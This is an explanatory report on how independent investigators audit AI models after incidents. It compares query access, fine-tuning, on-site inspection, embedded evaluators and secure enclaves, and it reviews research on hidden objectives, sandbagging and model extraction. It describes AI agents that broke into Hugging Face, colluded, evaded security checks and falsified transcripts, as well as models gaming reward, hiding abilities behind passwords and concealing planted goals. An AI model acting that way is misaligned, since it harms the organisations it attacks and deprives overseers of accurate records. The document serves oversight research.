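Investigators can avoid much of the sampling if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to words. Suppose an agent must answer yes or no to a harmful proposal and says yes once in 1,000 runs. Estimating that rate from the answers alone takes thousands of runs, but an investigator with the probabilities can read 0.001 from a single response. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering. The probability of the final word then depends on the reasoning before it, so the investigator still has to sample many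 lines of reasoning.

A fine-tuning interface lets the investigator upload training examples. The developer's servers train a copy of the model on those examples, and the investigator queries that copy without holding the weights.

The most ambitious addition is a service that runs white-box tools on the investigator's behalf. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) calls this "de facto white-box access". The investigator can examine activations, compute gradients and alter the model's internal state through the interface. According to the paper, this allows every technique possible with full white-box access except copying the parameters. In one version, the investigator experiments freely on a mock model with mock data to write the tests, then submits the finished code for the developer to run on the real model.

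Casper and colleagues called the design of such interfaces an open research problem, since an interface flexible enough for any test may also return enough information to rebuild part of the model. They proposed a process in which the developer could object to a particular request and someone else would decide. In an incident inquiry, those decisions would have to be quick, or the developer could use objections to delay the investigation. The interface also gives no access to the training data, source code or internal documents, which the developer has to provide separately.

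### How much investigative power is lost

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Their first objection was that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Auditors who see only outputs also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they produced the answer.

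They also argued that an auditor can use queries to prove that a failure exists, but never to prove that it doesn't. Their example is a model that might flatter users according to their politics. An auditor with query access can collect conversations and look for flattery, while one with white-box access can test whether a classifier detects the user's politics in the model's internal state. If it doesn't, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of harmless conversations.

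This survey of techniques established that deeper access allows more kinds of test, but it did not measure how much more often auditors with that access reach the right answer. To measure that, researchers have to plant a known problem in a model and let auditors with different levels of access look for it. A filter switch removes one of the objections to query-only access.

Anthropic ran such an "auditing game" in 2025, which Marks and colleagues published as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing what the scorer is meant to reward) and to keep this objective secret. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with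 the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries failed. This is the most direct comparison available, but only one team was limited to queries, and its failure could reflect skill or luck. It is also unclear from the game whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

An AI agent can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools (software for reading a model's internals) won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability and data search tools were key to winning. Anthropic had developed its agents on this game, so the percentages may not apply to others. Investigators with only remote access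 could still use the data search, because a developer can run it for them without exposing the weights or the full dataset.

*AuditBench* supports the opposite conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used four training recipes for each behaviour and trained all 56 resulting models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

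With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second model wrote a varied set of prompts:

- Raw text completion, in which the target continues a text outside the usual chat format, reached 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the target's answer, reached 51.6%.

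One target model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with it rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model was made to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, because its training had included many such users. The investigator followed up that clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

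The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Part of the problem was how the investigator used them. In one case, an interpretability tool identified features about competitive programming, which were directly relevant to the planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human expert or a stronger model might have done better.

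These results conflict with the 2025 game less than they seem to. None of the *AuditBench* tools searched the training data, which had been so useful in that game. The black-box gains came mostly from models trained on documents that described the planted behaviour. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models, which were trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing. An investigator would also have to ask for the three successful tools by name, since a normal chat interface doesn't include them.

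Auditors do worst against a model that someone has built to deceive them. In a project led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and white-box probes that looked for signs of deception. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

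The second team then received 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and this time it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to yield a reliable detection rate. The result still favours adding a fine-tuning interface to remote access, because a model's failure to carry out an attack when asked doesn't prove that it couldn't have done so. Fine-tuning is less useful for predicting whether the model would repeat the attack, because it changes the model.

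### Can more queries replace deeper access?

In a paper dated November 25, 2026, Goyal and colleagues treat an audit as having three resources: access to the model's internals, queries, and computing power. They train a small neural network to act as the auditor in each of three tasks and vary all three resources. If two combinations give equally good results, one resource can substitute for another.

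For two of the tasks, the auditor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Task | What more queries added | What deeper access added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with a moderately large auditor network | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
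| Detect that a developer returned the model's response to a different input | Nothing if the auditor saw only the prediction; otherwise helped up to about 100 queries per model | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detect lies by a language model | Raised AUROC by about 0.17 without internals and 0.06 with them | Raised AUROC by 0.13 for the layer nearest the output and 0.01 or less for each further layer |

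The first result follows from the task, since more outputs give a better estimate of a gap between average outputs. In the lie test, which used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, extra queries reduced the advantage of access to internals but didn't eliminate it. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

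The lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, even with full access and the most data. On some of these lies, it did no better than guessing. An incident investigator will rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the kind of deception at issue, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic guide.

The manipulation test matters for remote access because the developer's server sends every answer the investigator reads. In the test, an auditor who saw only a yes-or-no prediction could not tell that the developer had substituted another response. But the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and a language model's long reply gives an investigator more to check for consistency. Goyal and colleagues think many layers of internal activity would be harder to fake than a single output, though they did not test a developer who tried.

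The experiments show that the most useful resource depends on the question. They do not measure how much of one resource would make up for less of another in an incident investigation. They also left out access to training data and logs, as well as the auditor's freedom to choose each query based on the last answer, which matters a great deal to an investigator following a lead.

### Incident questions that queries answer well

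The auditors in these games had to discover what was wrong with a model. An incident investigator usually starts with an event and, if the developer cooperates, a transcript. This is a large advantage because, as Sheshadri and colleagues found, an investigator can easily check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but has trouble coming up with the right one. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave some automated auditors of coding agents sample transcripts of the target model on a related test, and found that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. Investigators should therefore publish what they had read before they began, along with the queries they sent.

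Queries are well suited to testing the immediate cause of a known behaviour, and they don't require a look inside the model. In the Hugging Face case, the makers of the security test estimate that 30–40% of its programs were impossible to break into by the required route. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. An investigator with access to the research model could give it only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. The agents also experimented with falsifying their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. The investigator could tell the model that no one would check the transcripts and see whether it still tried to falsify them.

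Such comparisons need many runs when the difference is small. Suppose the model cheats in 10% of runs with the original instructions and in 5% after a change. The investigator needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A couple of dozen runs are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 10%.

A failure to reproduce the behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the reconstruction as a test. Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can show awareness of being tested and can behave differently when they do. The investigator can make the reconstruction more realistic and look for signs of suspicion in the chain of thought, but asking the model cannot rule out that it recognised the test.

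Queries also reveal little about where a tendency came from. One researcher told METR's team that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on a message board. An investigator could confirm by querying the model that it follows such requests, but would need the training records to determine whether that training was responsible.

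### What can still leak

The weights stay with the developer, but the investigator receives the model's outputs, and a thief could train another model on them (distillation). *AuditBench* happens to show that copying one narrow behaviour takes little material. For half of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations written by a version of Claude. Only 3,000 of these demonstrated the planted behaviour, yet the models learned it. An investigator looking for a 1-in-1,000 event would collect about as many transcripts. Copying a model's general abilities would take far more, and more varied, material.

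Offering an investigator extra queries in place of deeper access therefore adds to the risk of distillation, since each extra answer could be used to train another model. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting queries to subjects related to the incident and watching for bulk collection on other subjects. Goyal and colleagues also note that people have extracted training data from models through ordinary query access, which could expose personal information or part of a confidential dataset.

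A stolen login is the more immediate danger. The thief who took METR's key in March used it on public models, but an incident investigator may hold a key to a model with its filters off or without training to refuse requests. Someone who stole that key could use the model for an attack at once, without needing the weights or the computers to run them. The developer can cut off the thief's access by cancelling the key, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy of the weights, but someone has to notice the theft first.

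The interface can also reveal part of the model itself, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrated. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for each of the *V* tokens (words or parts of words) the model could output next. Because *V* is much larger than *h*, the lists of scores vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can count these directions to learn *h*, the width of the model. The same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, up to an unknown linear transformation.

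"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also revealed the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that extracting that model's last layer would cost under $2,000. The method does not recover earlier layers. It relied on an interface that let customers see token probabilities and adjust the score of any token they chose. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

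An investigator with deeper access could repeat the extraction more easily. If the interface returned both the full scores and the activations that feed the last layer, the investigator would know everything in that layer's multiplication except the weights and could solve for them directly. The lie detector that Goyal and colleagues built needed only 256 numbers, which they produced by averaging the activations over the whole reply and compressing them. A developer could do that compression on its own servers and send only the result, or run the detector there and send only its score. The investigator would then get most of the benefit while the developer revealed much less about the model, but the investigator would have to trust the developer to run the calculation honestly.

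### The developer sees every question

The investigator's queries pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can work out what the investigator suspects. If a hundred reruns each leave out the same sentence of the system prompt, the developer can tell that the investigator suspects that sentence. Its lawyers can then prepare a defence before the investigator reaches a conclusion, and its engineers could retrain the model to behave well on the tested cases. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

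The investigator can insist that the developer freeze the model before the first query. It can also hide the real tests among decoys, but the decoys count against the rate limit. If nine queries in ten are decoys, 3,000 useful runs require 30,000 in total. The investigator can use a mock model to keep the trial and error of writing its code private, but the developer still sees the final code. To hide that too, the two sides would need something like a secure enclave. Without one, they can agree on which of the developer's staff may read the query logs and forbid those people to pass anything on to the legal or training teams, but the investigator cannot verify compliance from outside.

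## On-site inspection at the developer

A developer can give investigators access to more of its records on site than remotely, because raw transcripts, training data and source code can stay in the building.

### How an inspection works

The two sides first agree on which questions the inspectors may pursue, which dates and records they may examine, and what they may publish. The developer also vets the inspectors. It may ask who has employed or paid them in recent years, and it can object to anyone who works for a rival. Each inspector signs a confidentiality agreement.

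In the strictest form of on-site inspection, the inspectors leave phones, cameras and storage devices outside and work in a supervised room, on the developer's computers, which have no outside connection. If the inspectors want to use their own analysis software, they hand it over in advance so the developer can check that it won't copy data out. The computers log which files each person opens and which commands they run.

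Before the inspectors leave, someone reads everything they want to take with them and so learns what the inspectors suspect. If the developer's lawyers do this, the inspection has the same weakness as remote access, where the developer sees every query. A neutral reviewer could approve the notes instead and also keep the session logs.

On-site inspection avoids creating a second copy of the weights, which is what makes custody risky. A thief who breaks into the investigator's office may find notes and drafts, but not the model or the full transcripts. It is harder to control what the inspectors remember. Inspectors also depend on machines that the developer has prepared. They could read every file on a disk without knowing whether the developer had left some out, or whether the model file was the one that ran during the incident.

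### Source-code review in court

American courts have long used similar rooms when one company has to show its software to another. The federal court for northern California sets out the usual terms in a model protective order for patent cases. The owner puts the code on a secured computer, with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's reviewers may search the code but not copy it, and the owner may watch them only to prevent unauthorised copying. The reviewers can request paper copies of limited portions they need for court filings, and they must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

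The order also limits the risk that people will use what they remember. Each side names its experts in advance so the other can object. Anyone who sees the most sensitive technical material may not help draft patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

Parties have already used such terms for AI. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed to examine its training data on a secured computer at its San Francisco office, without internet access and with no phones or cameras in the room. In a related case that year, lawyers for *The New York Times* searched training data on machines that OpenAI had provided. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased about a week's work from one machine. The lawyers had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the lawyers had requested. Inspectors' work is also stored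 on the developer's machines, so they should arrange for a neutral party to keep a backup.

A judge can settle disputes over access in these cases and punish anyone who breaks the order. An investigator invited by the developer has no judge to turn to. If the developer refuses a request, the investigator can accept the refusal, disclose it publicly or leave.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

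The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of a breach. The site might be a military base or a commercial chemical plant with legitimate secrets, so the convention provides for managed access, which allows the host to shield sensitive items while OPCW inspectors work.

The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned or controlled substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to provide another way to settle the concern behind the inspection. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room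 from the doorway.

Suppose an AI incident investigator suspects that a developer trained its agents to obey requests from strangers. Under managed access, the developer could keep the sources and proportions of its training data secret but run the investigator's search for examples of such training. It would return the number of matches and a random sample of them, with unrelated details blacked out, which would give the investigator what the inquiry needed. If the investigator controlled the random selection, the developer could not choose only harmless examples.

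Hidden data is harder to notice than hidden equipment. An inspector can see equipment under a cover and ask about it, but can't see that a dataset is missing from the developer's list. An AI inspection would therefore have to begin with an inventory that the investigator could check against other records.

The convention requires the host to make an effort, which may fail. The inspectors' report must assess the access and cooperation they received, so a refusal is at least recorded in the findings. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and governments have tested the procedure mainly in exercises. The procedure offers AI investigators a carefully negotiated set of rules, but there is little evidence of how a determined host would behave under them.

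### Rooms built for classified material

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose auditing AI models in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure reading rooms that intelligence agencies and defence companies use for classified work. Visitors surrender their phones and belongings at the door. The walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, guards control the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. Auditors could have full access to a model there because taking the data out would be so hard.

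The proposal also includes a cheaper measure, a laptop that can only connect to the developer's research system. It has no working ports, so the auditor can't attach a drive or a printer. The developer can monitor the laptop for unusual activity and lock it remotely.

Like limits on data transfer, these measures protect weights far better than they protect short secrets. Someone writing five characters a second would need more than 12,000 years to copy the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example by hand. A hidden camera that captured 10,000 characters a second would need about six years.

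Volkov and colleagues believe SCIFs can easily be cost-effective, but they leave the cost analysis to later work. They don't know whether working in one would slow auditors down by 20% or by a factor of ten. Even a factor of two would mean that a six-day inspection got through only three days' worth of work.

They suggest placing the rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies so that more researchers could use them. If the weights moved to such a room, the developer would need to trust another site, much as it would under custody. A room with only locked-down terminals would avoid this, because the weights could stay in the developer's data centre.

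### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest public account of an on-site inspection after an AI incident comes from Wijk and colleagues. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them under contract, works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. On July 29, 2026, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the Hugging Face breach:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
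- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
- Did separate copies of the models work together?
- Did the design of the security test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates the team could examine, June 26 to July 13. METR took no payment apart from the free API credits. OpenAI agreed to let the team publish the broad scope and terms of the work, but kept the right to redact other confidential information.

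The team had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited it back twice, and each visit changed the findings.

| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; a full copy of the agents' message board late on the last day | A draft with no confident conclusions, because the team did not know how complete the data was |
| August 5–6 | About 285 transcripts and the full message board | A clearer account of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
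| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search, which brought the total to about 1,300 | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had falsified some transcript entries |

The investigators analysed the evidence on OpenAI's premises and did much of their editing elsewhere. After the first visit, OpenAI sent the partly written draft and some supporting material to the investigators' own accounts. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data.

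The team could tell that its transcripts were incomplete by comparing them with the agents' message board. The agents had improvised the board inside OpenAI's store of software packages, and OpenAI's copy contained about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. On the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the team found the writers of only three of these in its 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

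OpenAI then searched the test's transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the message board's address and shared the matches. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 99 to agents whose transcripts it now held. With a sample of that size, the true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so the team estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If the team had stopped after the first visit, as planned, it would have described the attack from less than a third of the evidence.

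Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. OpenAI's rate limit determined how fast they could work. OpenAI raised it from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If we assume, for illustration, that the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would have taken about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The team ran 12 passes over the full dataset, each looking for a different kind of behaviour.

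GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The team saw no sign that the reviewers were lying but was not confident it would have noticed if they were. Investigators could reduce this risk by bringing an openly available model from another developer into the room, though it might be less capable.

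### How far the inspection answered the five questions

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. The inspection was better at establishing what the agents did than at settling the other four questions an incident investigator needs to answer.

| Question | Answer | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | Mostly answered: about 95% of the agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | An independent link, such as a hash, between the transcripts and the model files |
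| What did it do? | Answered in detail for July 7–13 | Events after July 13 and attacks on other targets |
| Would it do it again? | Not answered | Access to the research model |
| Why did it do it? | Partly answered: many agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the scorer | The role of training |
| Are the records genuine? | Partly answered | Logs secured at the time by someone other than OpenAI |

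The team had some evidence that the records were genuine. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team saw no sign of redaction. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then. The team put events in order by estimating the time of each action from moments when an agent had seen a clock. It then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and its estimates were within a few minutes of them. This checked the team's method but was not independent evidence that the records were genuine, because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the exact times.

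OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. It says that by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board and could have altered the board's contents. The team thinks material changes were unlikely but can't rule them out. An earlier copy would have removed most of this doubt, whether or not outsiders were in the building.

### Limits from security, scope and time

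The team could not test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and removed it from research use. OpenAI's own researchers could not run it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had attacked another company, but it ruled out reruns under changed conditions. Keeping a sealed copy would at least allow those tests later. The published findings also leave out some confidential details, including part of the explanation of how OpenAI had trained and used the model.

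Most of the other gaps came from the agreed scope. The agreement left out three topics from the proposal METR had published the day before: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could have shown training records to the same three people in the same room without letting a copy leave the building.

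The inspectors also ran short of time and had little chance to read their search results on large joint projects and on how the agents organised their teams and evaded security checks. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct exact times for all the agents' actions with the time and computing power available. More days on site would have helped with both problems without exposing any new type of secret, although each extra day would have given the inspectors more to remember.

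Of the gaps in the table, only the inability to run the research model clearly came from a security restriction, and remote access would not have solved that. The unanswered questions are therefore weaker evidence of the limits of on-site inspection than they first appear.

### A precedent that depended on consent

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise a strong precedent. OpenAI admitted them while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the rate limits when they asked. OpenAI's researchers answered their questions during a busy period. When the team said its data was incomplete, OpenAI at first preferred to proceed with what the team had, but then spent time collecting more. These decisions made the final account much more reliable than the first draft.

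But OpenAI made all of those decisions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* objects that companies under examination still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. The scope of the OpenAI inspection supports this objection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The inspectors could not have tested this allegation because their agreement excluded any wider pattern of similar incidents.

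METR also depends on developers continuing to invite it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour helps readers judge the report, but any investigator without a legal right to enter would face the same pressure.

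The case is a good precedent for how to conduct an inspection, especially for checking records against each other and returning when the evidence is incomplete. It does not show what would happen if a developer refused an inspection. By October, according to Tom's Guide, METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, so at least one other developer had let outsiders examine its failures.

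### Evaluators who stay in the building

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and would follow models through training instead of arriving after something went wrong.

Embedded evaluators could fill some of the gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry. The incident began during internal testing, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught it. An embedded team would already have passed vetting and received its computers when an incident occurred. It could ask for logs before they disappeared, and it might know enough about the training to investigate the cause.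 It would also learn more of the developer's secrets than a visitor would in six days. If it had been reviewing the system that failed, someone else might need to lead the inquiry.

By the end of November, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Developer | Outside team | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks | Six people with employee-like access |
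| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture | Test models and safeguards | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Access to versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
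| OpenAI | Transluce, an AI research nonprofit | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Analyse and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to the original pledge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

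Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. When the information is important to an assessment, Anthropic generally tries to share it after internal approval. This resembles managed access, but no treaty obliges Anthropic to offer an alternative. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, so fewer people could leak it.

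Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture raises a different conflict of interest. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the partnership in September, acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund them.

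OpenAI's agreements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, says Apollo Research will be able to examine code, datasets and training results and query intermediate versions of models. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

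Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that their access falls short of what Altman promised. The terms support that conclusion, since the evaluators work under an agreement listing the claims they may examine, which employees don't usually need. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord signed in September. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company has retreated, because the accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't mention giving them the employee-level access Altman pledged. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller arrangement.

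Several teams have secured the right to describe what they could not examine, so readers can tell whether a team looked for a problem and found nothing or was unable to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such disclosure "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions under which its staff will work.

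The rules for interviewing staff could matter most after an incident. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

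Employees may also be afraid to speak. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, says OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

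By early December 2026, the pledges had brought METR's team into Anthropic and led to signed agreements at OpenAI, but no embedded team appears to have published an incident investigation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. To cover incidents, the agreements would also need to specify whether a team may drop its planned assessment when one occurs, and who can order the developer to preserve the evidence while the team gets started.

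## Secure enclaves

With remote access or on-site inspection, the investigator has to trust the developer's machines, and the developer can see which tests the investigator runs. A secure enclave addresses both problems. Its hardware attests to what it has loaded, and it is designed to keep each side from reading what the other puts in.

### Why investigators need privacy as well

Most proposals for outside access concentrate on the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the outsider's secrets need protection too. They define the problem with sets. *P*ₘ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*ₑ is what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ are the same things in the other direction. A mutual privacy problem exists when

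*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to keep to itself.

The first overlap is familiar, since it includes the weights and the training data. The second is less obvious because a developer has no direct need to read an investigator's tests. But the developer wants assurance that the investigator is staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the investigator work, which exposes the tests.

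Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons for keeping tests private. A developer that has seen the questions may train on them, even by accident, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. They compare a developer that games a known test to Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accused in 2015 of selling cars whose software recognised emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully only during the test. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it controls the system and usually knows when outsiders are testing it. An investigator may also be unable to verify a developer's promise to keep no logs.

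One objection to this secrecy is that people can't judge the quality of tests they can't see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, or hiding only the most sensitive tests. An incident investigator could also publish the tests once the runs are over, but couldn't use them again. Another objection is that a developer who knows the method can help. Anthropic's researchers said this after METR, then called ARC, did an early audit of one of their models. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can share what it knows about the model without seeing the tests, and that independence may be worth some repeated work.

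### The protocol step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe working versions of the protocol. Leaving out their differences, it runs as follows:

1. **The two sides agree on the code.** This covers the program that runs the model, the program that applies the tests and the rule for what may leave. Each side can give the other a mock version of its secret material to write and debug the code with.
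2. **One party starts the enclave**, on its own machine or a rented one. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
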